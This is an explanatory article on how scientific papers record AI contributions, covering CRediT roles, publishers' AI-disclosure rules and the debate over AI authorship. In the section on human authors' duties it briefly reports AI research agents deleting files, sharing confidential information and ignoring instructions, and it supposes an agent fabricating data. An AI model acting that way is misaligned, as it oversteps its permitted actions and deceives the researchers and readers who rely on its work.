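# Recording what AI systems contributed to scientific papers

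## Authorship, contribution statements and the fourteen CRediT roles

A scientific paper's contribution statement, usually near the end, records who did which part of the work. Authors often write it with the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of fourteen roles such as "software" and "funding acquisition". Journal editors, research funders and publishers drew up the list in the early 2010s to describe the work of people. Generative AI systems, such as large language models, now do several of the same jobs, including writing code, analysing data, proving theorems and drafting text. Authors who use these systems have to decide whether, where and in what terms to record what the systems did, starting from conventions developed for human teams.

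### What a byline tells a reader

The byline is the list of authors under a paper's title. Those listed receive credit, on which careers and funding depend. They also become accountable for the work, with a duty to answer questions about it and correct it. Readers have to guess what each person did to earn a place on the list.

For a long time it was not hard to guess who had done what on a paper, because most papers had few authors. *Beyond authorship* (Brand, Allen and colleagues, 2015) puts the average at roughly two per paper in the 1930s and for four decades afterwards. By 2000 the average in high-ranking medical journals was seven, and some papers now have hundreds or thousands of authors.

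The order of authors' names is informative only to readers who know the field's custom. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) describes the usual order in data visualization and human-computer interaction (HCI). The person who did the most goes first, the main supervisor goes last, and the others go in between, usually in descending order of contribution. Economists usually list names alphabetically, and some teams alphabetize only the middle of the list. Coauthors from different fields, such as an economist and a biologist, may therefore disagree about what second place means. Brand and colleagues also cite a finding that economists whose surnames begin with an early letter are somewhat more likely to get tenure or win a prestigious prize, so alphabetical order isn't neutral either.

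Some bylines are wrong. A gift author, also called a guest or honorary author, is listed without having made a real contribution, while a ghost author did substantial work but is not listed. Readers cannot detect either problem from the byline alone. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), the US body that now maintains the taxonomy, includes both problems among the reasons for CRediT in its short history, *Origins of CRediT*.

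In 1997 the medical editor Drummond Rennie and two co-authors proposed in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the notion of "author" be replaced with "contributor", because nobody can assign credit or blame without knowing what each person did. Journals continued to list authors, but several medical and life-science publishers began to ask for contribution statements, as Brand and colleagues recount. The Public Library of Science (PLOS) gave authors a fixed list of roles to choose from, while *Nature* took free text. Many publishers that collected the information never printed it.

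### Who counts as an author

The best-known test of authorship in biomedicine comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
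2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for every aspect of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The first two concern work already done, while the fourth is a promise about the future that covers the whole paper, including the parts other people wrote.

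Anyone who meets fewer than four of the ICMJE criteria is a contributor but not an author, and the authors should name them in the acknowledgements and specify what they did. ICMJE lists activities that do not justify authorship on their own, including raising funds, general supervision of a research group, and language editing. Anyone who meets the first criterion must have the chance to meet the others, so a team may not exclude a colleague who did the research by never showing them the draft.

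The authors, not the editors, decide together who passes this test, so the journal prints the byline largely on their word. If they cannot agree, their institution investigates. Other bodies require less. Harvard Medical School's rules, as Brand and colleagues quote them, give authorship to everyone who made "substantial intellectual contributions", with no requirement to draft or review the text. Someone could therefore be an author under one rule but only be acknowledged under another for the same work.

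ICMJE acknowledges that a byline does not show what each person did to qualify as an author, and it strongly encourages journals to publish contributions as well. It adds that a policy of publishing contributions does not settle how much work, or what quality of work, qualifies someone as an author.

### How CRediT came about

On 16 May 2012, Harvard University hosted an invitation-only workshop on the problem, with support from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder. According to FORCE11, a community concerned with scholarly communication, people worried that opaque contributions sent credit to the wrong places and left nobody able to tell who was responsible for the integrity of a given result. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When a scholar is one among 500* (2014) reports that participants also discussed how much attribution customs differ between disciplines.

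Some of the participants then drafted a short list of roles, based on existing acknowledgements and free-text statements. In 2013 they sent a survey testing the draft to 1,200 corresponding authors, and about 230 gave feedback. More than 85% of those found the list easy to use, and 45% thought it described their latest paper more accurately than the statement the journal had printed. The group published these results as a commentary in *Nature* in 2014. Brand and colleagues, who include the organizers, call the results "overwhelmingly positive", which is generous given that four in five recipients did not answer and the survey reached mainly life scientists.

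A working group of 17 people from publishers, funders and universities revised the roles during the second half of 2014 and put them out for public comment. The final version merged the draft's two "investigation" roles into one and added "validation", a role for checking results. A clear majority of the roughly 100 commenters agreed with every term.

Journals began to use CRediT in 2015. *Transparency in authors’ contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (McNutt, Bradford and colleagues, 2018) urged journals in general to adopt it. NISO started work on a formal standard in 2020. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the standard on 14 January 2022, and NISO published it on 8 February as ANSI/NISO Z39.104-2022. Becoming a formal standard did not change CRediT's content, and Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing,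 Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* that everyone is still using version 1.0, from 2015.

### The fourteen roles

The definitions below shorten the official ones in NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*. The examples come from a longer list that Hosseini and colleagues published to help authors choose roles.

| Role | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas; forming or changing the overall aims | Developing a hypothesis |
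| Methodology | Designing methods; creating models | Deciding how to select participants |
| Software | Writing, implementing and testing code | Debugging a program |
| Validation | Checking that results and other outputs can be reproduced | Replicating a result |
| Formal analysis | Applying statistical, mathematical or computational techniques to data | Testing whether two groups differ |
| Investigation | Performing experiments; collecting data or evidence | Searching the literature |
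| Resources | Providing materials, samples, patients, instruments or computing power | Calibrating equipment |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data | Keeping track of versions of a dataset |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft, including substantive translation | Drafting much of a section |
| Writing – review & editing | Criticism and revision by members of the research group | Revising after peer review |
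| Visualization | Preparing figures and other displays | Drawing a chart |
| Supervision | Leading and overseeing the research; mentoring | Setting milestones |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | Recruiting participants |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money | Writing a grant proposal |

One person may hold several roles, several people may share one, and authors leave out any role that does not apply. The boundaries between roles take some learning. For example, recruiting volunteers for a trial is project administration, but collecting data from them is investigation. The roles can fit less well outside the laboratory sciences. Solen and colleagues asked 21 researchers in visualization and HCI to describe one of their recent papers with CRediT. Several were confused by "visualization", which means making the paper's figures, not researching visualization.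 Many had designed something as part of the study but found no role for design, so they put that work under "software" or "resources".

When people share a role, the authors may mark each person's contribution as "lead", "equal" or "supporting". The US National Library of Medicine, which hosts the documentation for a common file format for journal articles, explains in *Degree of Contribution* that "equal" applies only when everyone in the role contributed equally. If two people shared the main work and a third helped, the first two are both "lead" and the third is "supporting". The marks are optional, and NISO describes them as "not currently part of the CRediT standard", so each publisher decides whether to ask for them. Without them, a person who wrote nearly all the code and a person who fixed one bug are listed the same way under "software".

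### Reading a statement

Brand and colleagues ended their 2015 article with a CRediT statement of their own, as a model for others. They arranged it by role. Arranged by person, it comes to this:

- **Amy Brand:** conceptualization; investigation; writing – original draft; writing – review & editing; project administration; funding acquisition
- **Liz Allen:** conceptualization; investigation; project administration; funding acquisition
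- **Micah Altman:** methodology; formal analysis; investigation; writing – original draft; writing – review & editing
- **Marjorie Hlava:** investigation; writing – review & editing
- **Jo Scott:** methodology; formal analysis

The contribution statement shows who did what, which the byline does not. Brand and Allen had the idea and obtained the funding. Altman and Scott designed the method and did the analysis, so questions about the numbers should go to them. Allen is second in the byline, which in many fields would suggest the second-largest share of the work, but a note beside the statement explains that everyone after Brand is listed alphabetically.

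The statement does not include degrees of contribution, so readers cannot tell whether Brand or Altman wrote most of the draft. Four people are listed under "investigation", with no indication of what each of them did. Counting roles does not help much, since six small roles can involve less work than two large ones.

A reader also cannot use the statement to check who deserved to be an author. Allen and Scott have no writing role, although ICMJE's second criterion requires every author to draft the text or review it critically. Perhaps they reviewed it and nobody recorded that, or perhaps they did not and the authors were following a different rule. NISO states that the CRediT taxonomy "is not designed to determine authorship", and its roles do not match ICMJE's criteria. Funding acquisition is a CRediT role, but it does not make anyone an author under ICMJE's rules. ICMJE also requires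 authors to approve the final version and agree to be accountable, and none of the fourteen roles corresponds to either condition.

Brand and colleagues recommend listing everyone who held a role, including people outside the byline who appear only in the acknowledgements. They don't fully follow this in their own article, where they thank 14 other members of the working group for critical review of the taxonomy and add that these people are not responsible for the article, but give them no roles.

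Free text can record things that a list of roles cannot. Solen and colleagues described their own contributions in four formats, one of them a short narrative. In the narrative, they explain that the project grew out of a conversation between Solen and McNutt, and that Willett joined later, once the other two realised how much he knew about the subject. They also credit Willett and McNutt with building two prototype tools for writing contribution statements, but they mention only elsewhere in the paper that both tools "made significant use of AI coding".

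### How widely journals use CRediT

Allen, Kiermer and colleagues searched the full texts in Dimensions, a large database of research publications, for their 2025 paper *The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) at ten*. They found CRediT roles in more than 3.2 million articles, preprints and conference papers from 2015 to 2024. In 2024, 848,841 outputs included the roles, or 22.5% of those with available full text.

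Publishers' requirements vary widely. PLOS requires CRediT in all its journals and collects the roles through its submission system. Hosseini and colleagues report that many others accept a prose statement at the end of the manuscript, which software cannot easily pass on to other databases. Elsevier, MDPI, Springer Nature and Frontiers publish the most papers with CRediT roles, but these are absolute numbers and all four are very large publishers. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, made the same objection to the study's comparisons between countries, in which China comes first. They also pointed out that papers with searchable full text may not be typical of all papers, and that two of the study's authors work for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions.

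Contribution statements are hard to count because authors write them in many ways. For *Open Research Indicators*, Arthur, Barnett and colleagues had two organizations search for CRediT roles in articles that eight British universities had published in 2023. Digital Science found them in 1,507 of 17,679 articles, about 9%. OpenAIRE, a European open-science organization, found them in 2,344 of roughly 12,500, about 19%. University staff then checked samples by hand and found that Digital Science's program had caught only 35% of the articles that used CRediT roles, while OpenAIRE's had caught 94%. The software missed phrases such as "conceptualized the study" and wrongly counted ordinary uses of words that are also role names. Digital Science has since raised its rate to 83%, but with more false positives. The 22.5% comes from a further developed version of the Digital Science method, which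 agreed closely with publishers' own data where the two could be compared. It is a fair estimate of how often the role names appear in papers, but, as the PREreview reviewers noted, it cannot show whether teams assigned the roles with care or filled them in because the publisher insisted.

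## What journals, conferences and preprint servers require authors to disclose

A CRediT statement covers the people who worked on a paper. Journals and conferences ask authors to report AI use separately, in an AI disclosure, which states whether and how they used AI tools. The first of these rules appeared in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and several large publishers rewrote theirs in 2026. The rules all hold people responsible for the whole paper, but they differ on which uses authors have to report, and many give little guidance on how much detail to include.

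### Who sets the rules

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, issued a short position statement in February 2023. Under COPE (2023), an AI tool cannot be an author, and authors who use one to write, make images, or collect or analyse data must report in the methods section which tool they used and how. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) adopted this wording for its journals in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The wording fits mathematics papers awkwardly because they seldom have a methods section.

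ICMJE, the committee of medical editors behind the four authorship criteria, added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask about AI use at submission, and authors should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that authors should name the tool and its purpose.

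COPE and ICMJE give advice, which publishers turn into conditions for their own journals. Several publishers issued new or updated rules in 2026. Elsevier updated its policy in June, and Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, and Oxford University Press both announced new guidelines on 10 September. PLOS's *Research integrity* records that the publisher combined its rules for authors, editors and reviewers into one policy that year and clarified what authors must disclose. Routledge (2026) explained the changes to *PLOS Medicine*'s authors on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

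COPE, ICMJE, Springer Nature, Elsevier and the *Science* journals do not accept AI systems as authors, mainly because these systems cannot take responsibility for the work.

### What journals want to know

Most of the publishers distinguish between AI that helped with the research and AI that helped with the manuscript. Authors report research use in the methods section, as they would any other instrument or software, and manuscript help in a declaration or the acknowledgements. The table compares the main rules. The entries for *Science* and PLOS are based on summaries by Manusights, a company whose website describes journals' AI policies. Those for Springer Nature and Elsevier are based on Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* and Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*.

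| Body | Uses to disclose | Exempt uses | Where | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use in producing the submitted work | No clear exemption | Cover letter and the relevant part of the paper | Tool, purpose, how authors used it |
| COPE | Writing, images, data collection, data analysis | No exemption | Methods or a similar section | Tool, how authors used it |
| Springer Nature | Generative AI in research or writing, including copy editing | No clear exemption | Methods for research; "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper | Tool version, dates, prompts, extent of the AI contribution |
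| Elsevier | Research use; substantive help with the manuscript | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks; assistive technology for disabled authors | Methods for research; declaration just before the references; captions for some images | Tool, purpose, oversight; for research also version and developer |
| *Science* journals (Manusights) | Drafting, translation, formatting of charts; code that changes what a program does; generating or analysing data | Polishing language, literature searches, gathering references, tidying code | Cover letter; acknowledgements for writing; methods for research | Model name and version |
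| PLOS (Manusights) | AI that generates or revises content or supports the research | Improving the language | Methods, acknowledgements or figure legend | Tool, how authors used it, parts affected, how authors checked the output |

The differences matter most for small, everyday uses. Suppose a team uses a language model to smooth its English, gather references and write the analysis code. For a *Science* journal, the team has to declare only the code. For an Elsevier journal, it describes the code in the methods section and mentions the reference gathering in the declaration, along with the language help if the model substantively changed sentence structure. For a Springer Nature journal, it should declare all three uses.

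Even a single publisher's guidance can be unclear about whether authors need to disclose using AI to polish language. Springer Nature's summary of risk levels lists language polishing among the low-risk uses, for which disclosure "enhances trust", and that sounds optional. But in its answers to common questions, the publisher says authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* is no clearer. It describes spelling and grammar correction as generally acceptable, but in the same passage it tells authors to disclose "if and how" they used AI. An acceptable use may still need disclosure, so a cautious author would mention it.

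Springer Nature asks for the most detail. Its list of dates, versions and prompts suits a researcher who asked a chatbot a few questions, but is less suited to an AI agent, which carries out many steps on its own and may generate far more text along the way than a paper can hold. PLOS's shorter list includes which parts of the work the tool affected and how the authors checked its output, both of which a reader would probably want to know.

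Elsevier supplies a model declaration in which authors fill in the name of the tool and their reason for using it. The rest is fixed text confirming that they reviewed and edited the output "as needed" and take full responsibility. Elsevier also wants authors to document the extent of their oversight, but authors who copy the model sentence all report the same oversight, whether they checked every line or skimmed the result. It advises authors to keep a separate record of prompts, outputs and edits, which editors may ask to see.

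Publishers have stricter rules for images than for text. Elsevier forbids authors to create or alter primary research images, such as microscope pictures and patient scans, with AI tools, but it allows AI-assisted charts if they are derived directly from the data by a reproducible method. Springer Nature refuses AI-generated images, with a few exceptions, and the *Science* journals allow them only with the editors' permission.

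### When disclosure may not be enough

Some uses are prohibited even if authors disclose them, and it is not always clear which ones. Springer Nature sorts uses into three levels. Green covers help with expression and organization. Amber covers uses that may influence interpretation, such as suggesting a statistical test or finding patterns in data, and these require both disclosure and human checking. Red covers prohibited uses.

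One red example is generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions with AI and "presenting them as human-derived". Another is letting a language model produce the core reasoning "without disclosure". Taken literally, both examples forbid only concealment, so authors who reported that an AI system had proposed their hypothesis would comply. However, the press release *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (2026) lists "using AI to generate conclusions" as forbidden without that qualification, and the guidance elsewhere tells authors not to have AI interpret data or write whole manuscripts. Authors whose AI agent both ran and interpreted an experiment can't tell from these texts whether full disclosure would be enough, so it would be sensible to ask the editor before submitting.

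Elsevier, by contrast, accepts AI in study design, code development and data analysis if the authors describe its use in the methods section. It objects to sections of the manuscript that a tool generated "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author". An AI-run experiment might therefore be acceptable in an Elsevier journal if the authors interpreted the results themselves.

### What happens to authors who do not disclose

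The penalties are mostly discretionary. ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may require corrective action and may count as misconduct "in some circumstances", and leaves journals to identify those circumstances. COPE's revised retraction guidelines go further, listing undisclosed AI use among the forms of misrepresentation for which journals should retract a paper (Library Learning Space, 2025). When the *Science* journals lifted their ban on AI-generated text in November 2023, they reserved the right to decline manuscripts if authors used AI inappropriately, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. Elsevier may reject manuscripts with fabricated references.

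*AI in research* (2026), an article from the publisher Frontiers, argues against treating every AI-related problem as misconduct while the boundaries of acceptable use are still unclear. That seems fair for an author who didn't disclose AI copy editing, since the rules on it vary so much, but it is much less persuasive for an author who hid that a model had produced the data.

### Computer science conferences

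In computer science, conferences matter at least as much as journals, and their rules tend to be thinner. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined the policies of 65 leading conferences, of which 35 had a disclosure rule. They also examined the policies of four societies that many conferences follow:

- the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM);
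- the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE);
- the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL);
- the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

ACM's policy has the widest reach, since 21 of the conferences cite or copy it. ACM lets authors create content with generative AI if they disclose this fully in the paper, but they may not list the tool as an author. It suggests putting the disclosure in the acknowledgements and advises authors who are unsure to "err on the side of caution" and disclose. It also offers a sample sentence stating that ChatGPT generated sections of the work "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." Authors can comply with the policy by imitating that sentence, but readers will learn almost nothing about what the tool contributed.

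Mohapatra and Pruthi found that ACM and ACL explain which uses call for disclosure, based on how new the generated text is or whether the tool helped with research or with writing. AAAI and IEEE ask authors to disclose any use. None of the four specifies what details a disclosure must contain. Each society has made only one to four minor revisions to its policy since early 2023, while the tools have gone from chatbots that answer questions to agents that can run experiments.

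The large machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, publish new instructions for authors every year, so last year's rules may no longer hold. Mohapatra and Pruthi write that ICLR has an established disclosure policy and that NeurIPS stresses human intellectual contribution, integrity and verification.

### No request for CRediT roles

The journal and society policies described above organize AI disclosure by tool, by purpose or by section of the paper. None asks authors to report AI use by CRediT role. The separation is clearest at PLOS, where authors must give CRediT roles for people but report AI use elsewhere in the paper. Routledge's editorial on the new AI policy lists his own roles as conceptualization and the two writing roles. If a language model wrote most of the code for a PLOS paper, the contribution statement may name a person under "software" while the methods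 section describes the model's part. Readers have to find both and work out how the person and the model divided the coding.

### How well researchers understand the rules

Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers around the world before it updated its guidelines. Heaton (2026) reports in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* that 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, although support for disclosure was strong. Only 36% kept records of their AI use during research, so many of the others would have to write a disclosure from memory. The survey also found that 44% worried that a disclosure would make people think less of their work. One respondent who was unsure what to disclose usually tried to make any AI use undetectable.

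The survey analysts sorted respondents into five types. The group they call "frustrated trailblazers" had gained the most from AI and was also the most concerned about the paperwork of disclosing its use. Journals most need good disclosures from this group, since its members presumably have the most to report.

Oxford now expects book and article authors to be transparent about any "significant" use of AI tools. Authors don't have to list trivial uses, but they must still judge which uses are significant, and the respondents were unsure how to make that kind of judgement. Heaton also mentions continuing work on a global reporting standard for AI disclosure, which might reduce the differences between publishers.

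### Disclose everything, or only what matters?

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed AI disclosures immediately. He bases much of his case in *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) on his time on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than it expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, he judged at least 12 to be low-quality and heavily dependent on AI. Half of these were obvious, but the rest took more work to detect. One of the latter received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA only guarantees that reviewers will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, so a paper like that has a reasonable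 chance of being accepted.

In another case, a language model wrote the entire submission, and the authors admitted in their reply to the reviewers that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human reviewers, and they planned to use the reviewers' comments to train their paper-writing model further.

Kretschmer argues more generally that scientists should be forthright and, when in doubt, give more detail than strictly necessary. He follows his own advice in a two-sentence note at the top of the essay. There he names the model he used (GPT-5.6 Sol) and four jobs it did, including looking for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that he wrote all the text himself. The note's brevity weakens the objection that detailed disclosure is a heavy burden, at least when AI use is light.

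Kretschmer's evidence supports part of his conclusion better than the rest. SODA already required disclosure, but by his account the rule was vague, authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few of the well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be useful. A more precise rule would help with the well-intentioned authors. It would do less about people who submit papers they have not read, because someone willing to do that can also leave a form blank or fill it in falsely, though a clear rule would give a committee firmer grounds for rejecting such a paper once it found out. Kretschmer does not expect disclosure to solve all of the problems. His figures also come from one reviewer's share of one conference's submissions, and because these were anonymous, he could only guess who was behind the worst of them.

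One argument against requiring authors to report every use of AI is that readers could easily miss a sentence about an AI-generated hypothesis among mentions of spell-checking and formatting. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, but ratings varied widely by task. Respondents thought disclosure was usually necessary for generating synthetic datasets, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses, but rarely necessary for improving readability, finding literature, formatting references or suggesting a title. They also considered it less necessary when a person had taken most of the initiative and checked the output closely.

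Based on their survey, Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend that venues sort research tasks by whether disclosing AI use is mandatory, recommended or optional, and that they provide a template for the details. Respondents were recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, and their opinions varied widely, so the exact ranking of tasks should not carry much weight. The broad pattern still makes sense, because readers need to know about AI involvement where it affects what they should check.

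Kretschmer and the critics of blanket rules largely agree about major uses of AI. If a theorem's proof came mostly from a language model, the survey's pattern suggests disclosure under either approach, because the work involved a central research task and little human initiative. Both sides also want more detailed disclosures than authors now give. They disagree about minor uses, where Kretschmer would rather have too much information than too little. Task-based rules save authors and readers time, but they rely on authors to classify their own use honestly, and an author with something to hide can describe a generated proof as help with wording. A venue could reasonably require a detailed account of AI contributions to ideas, proofs, data, code and analysis, and accept a single line, or nothing, for language editing.

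### Which rules apply to alignment research

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, has no disclosure rule of its own. An alignment paper must meet the rules of the venue where it is published, which are ACM's policy at a conference that follows ACM and the publisher's policy in a Springer Nature or Elsevier journal.

Much alignment research appears first, or only, as a preprint on arXiv. In January 2023, arXiv announced that authors should report significant use of generative AI tools in line with the standards of their subject, and should not list such tools as authors. For alignment researchers, the nearest such standards are those of the computer science conferences, which seldom give details.

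Other work appears on AI companies' own websites or on discussion sites such as the Alignment Forum. Authors who publish there submit nothing to a journal or conference, so the rules above do not bind them, although a company or forum may have its own. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth version, address researchers, research organizations and funders directly, wherever the work appears. However, they are recommendations, and no editor checks disclosures against them before publication.

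The usual split between research and writing also does not distinguish the roles a language model can have in an alignment paper. The model may be the system under test, grade another model's answers, or propose the experiment. Elsevier would have authors report all three uses in the methods section. That section could identify the model under test by name, version and developer without disclosing that the same model also designed the test. Authors therefore need to state each of the model's roles separately, even where the venue asks only for the tool's name.

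### Finding out what a submission needs

An author can settle most questions in a few steps:

1. **Find the current rule.** Start with the journal's instructions or this year's call for papers, and follow any link to the publisher's or society's policy. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, advises authors to check before each submission and not to rely on memory.
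2. **List what each AI tool did.** Keep research tasks apart from help with the manuscript, and include code, figures and references.
3. **Compare each use with the rule.** Look for forbidden uses first, then for exemptions. If a major use falls in a grey area, ask the editor or programme chair. If a minor one does, disclose it, as both ACM and Leung recommend.
4. **Put each item where the venue wants it.** This may be the methods section, a declaration, the acknowledgements, a caption, the cover letter or several of these.
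5. **Give specific details.** If the venue does not list any, name the tool and version, what it did, which parts of the work it affected and who checked the output.
6. **If no rule applies, borrow one.** COPE's statement is a sensible minimum. The policy of the venue where the paper may go next is a better choice, because the authors will have to meet it then anyway.

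## Whether to name an AI system as an author or contributor

Most journals don't allow AI systems to be listed as authors. This rule doesn't settle where else to record a system that wrote the code or proposed the hypothesis. Companies and individuals who publish on their own websites must also decide for themselves whether to list an AI system as an author, so they need to know whether the argument for the journals' ban is good.

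### Places for an AI system in a paper

| Place | What readers usually take from an entry there | Drawback for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Byline | This author deserves credit and will answer for the paper | The system cannot take on that duty |
| Contribution statement | This contributor did these tasks | Readers may assume that the contributor also answers for them |
| Methods section | The researchers used this instrument or procedure | Ideas and drafting do not fit well |
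| Acknowledgements | This helper did not do enough to be an author | Thanks are often vague about the work |
| Separate declaration | The authors used this tool for these purposes | It stands apart from the list of what people did |

A paper can use several of these places at once. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review for *Frontiers in Genetics*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) compare AI agents to other research tools, such as statistics software and electron microscopes. They would therefore disclose the use of an agent in the methods section, with further details in an appendix if necessary. They care less about where the disclosure appears than about whether readers can find it easily and learn from it what difference the AI system made.

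### The argument from accountability

In the winter of 2022–23, some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. In *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, Resnik and Hosseini (2025) describe the two extremes of the debate that followed. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it made a substantial contribution. Thorp argued that AI systems could not be authors and that researchers should not use them to prepare manuscripts. Most of the research community took a middle position, allowing researchers to use AI but requiring them to disclose it.

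AI agents that can run a whole study reopen the question, because they now do work that would earn a person a place in the byline. Resnik and colleagues still say no, for reasons that come to this:

1. An author must be morally responsible for the paper, because someone has to answer for it if, for example, the data turn out to be unreliable.
2. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible for anything.
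3. A moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to fulfil them.
4. Current AI agents have neither the understanding nor the motivation.
5. Current AI agents therefore cannot be authors, however much of the work they did.

The argument depends on a distinction between causing something and being morally responsible for it. Resnik and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but we blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise. Resnik and colleagues add that many journals require every author to consent to publication, and that only a moral agent can give valid consent.

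An AI system can explain its work, and may do so more fluently than a graduate student. This doesn't affect the argument, because explaining a result is not the same as committing to stand behind it.

The most disputable step is the claim that AI agents lack moral understanding and motivation. Resnik and colleagues support it by listing things that current systems have not been shown to have, including a body, consciousness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt. They acknowledge that the issue is controversial and that some philosophers require less for moral agency. They also allow that future systems might qualify, but see no reason to treat today's systems as if they already did.

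An editor can keep AI systems out of the byline without settling what they understand or whether they are conscious. A journal cannot summon a language model to a misconduct inquiry, the model has no career to damage, and the company that runs it may withdraw it a year after the paper appears. New institutions could change some of these facts, so this practical argument is narrower than one that depends on a theory of consciousness.

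### What the human authors take on

People have to answer for the paper if the AI system cannot. Resnik and colleagues assign scientists who use AI agents the duties of oversight, disclosure and accountability.

Oversight means staying involved throughout the project. Scientists should treat the agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback. This takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Resnik and colleagues accept the lost time because agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and ignored instructions.

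They want authors to disclose exactly what the agent contributed, such as whether it designed the experiments or only carried them out. They also ask for the system's name, model, version and training data, although few users of a commercial model could supply the training data.

Accountability covers what happens after publication. Authors answer questions from other scientists and the public, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct. If an AI agent fabricates data, Resnik and colleagues would hold the human scientist morally responsible.

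They expect some researchers to find this too harsh, since a professor is not usually held fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They answer that otherwise nobody would be responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* calls this danger a "responsibility gap" and suggests that institutions may need new staff, such as specialists in validating AI output.

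Avoiding a gap is a good reason for a person to accept the duty in advance, but it does not show that this person is to blame for every hidden fault. A scientist who checked the agent's data carefully and missed a fabricated record owes readers a correction, but has done less wrong than one who never looked. US federal rules allow for some of this difference, because they permit a misconduct finding against someone who acted recklessly without intending harm. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing the output. They concede that charging a scientist with misconduct committed by an AI agent would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

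### Human authors who cannot answer for the whole paper

Levy (2024) gives the best reply to the accountability argument in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. He agrees that AI systems cannot take responsibility for a paper, which he understands as asserting its conclusions and vouching for them as the product of reliable methods. But he argues that a great many human authors can't do this either.

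Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, mentions co-authors who specialize in data analysis and may barely understand the hypothesis. In a multi-site medical trial, someone may do essential work at one site but be unable to comment usefully on the rest. Sometimes even the lead author can't vouch for every part. Some sciences also rely on models that developed over many years in ways nobody can now reconstruct, so no one can fully answer for the results.

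Levy sees two ways to read ICMJE's requirement that authors be accountable for every aspect of the work. If authors must personally be able to vouch for everything, many current authors don't meet the requirement. If they only need to make sure that someone investigates any problem, the requirement is too weak, because a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do that.

He concludes that the research community has three options:

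| Rule for authorship | Effect on human co-authors | Effect on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial intellectual contribution, with no accountability | They remain authors | Some may already qualify |
| Accountability for the whole paper | Many lose authorship, perhaps in return for a lesser status | Excluded |
| A significant contribution, with accountability for that contribution alone | Those who qualify in practice remain authors | Excluded |

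AI systems qualify as authors under only one of these rules, the one that drops accountability. Levy describes accountability for one's own contribution as the least disruptive option, because it keeps current authors in place and lets authorship keep guiding decisions about jobs, promotions and grants. He doesn't argue that dropping accountability is the best choice. His article refutes the claim that every author answers for the whole paper, at least as a description of how science works, but it gives no independent reason to name an AI system as an author. A statistician can answer for a paper's statistics without being able to judge its biology, but a language model that did the same analysis cannot answer for any of it.

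Levy also dismisses the weaker reading of ICMJE's rule too quickly. The coordinator in his example would meet the accountability criterion but not the one requiring a substantial contribution to the research, and ICMJE requires authors to meet all four criteria. On the weaker reading, the statistician can honestly promise to make sure someone investigates a problem with the biology. An AI system can produce the same promise, but nobody could rely on it to act when a complaint arrives two years later.

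Under local accountability, each specialist in an all-human team can answer for one part of the paper, and together they may cover all of it. But if an AI agent does the statistics and no one on the team understands them, no one can answer for that part. The team then needs to find someone who can check the analysis and take responsibility for it before publication.

Anyone who wants to list AI systems as authors has to argue separately that authorship should record only contribution. The most appealing reason to list them is honesty, since a paper that names only people may suggest that people did all the work, but authors can correct that impression without making the system an author.

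### Contributors who are not authors

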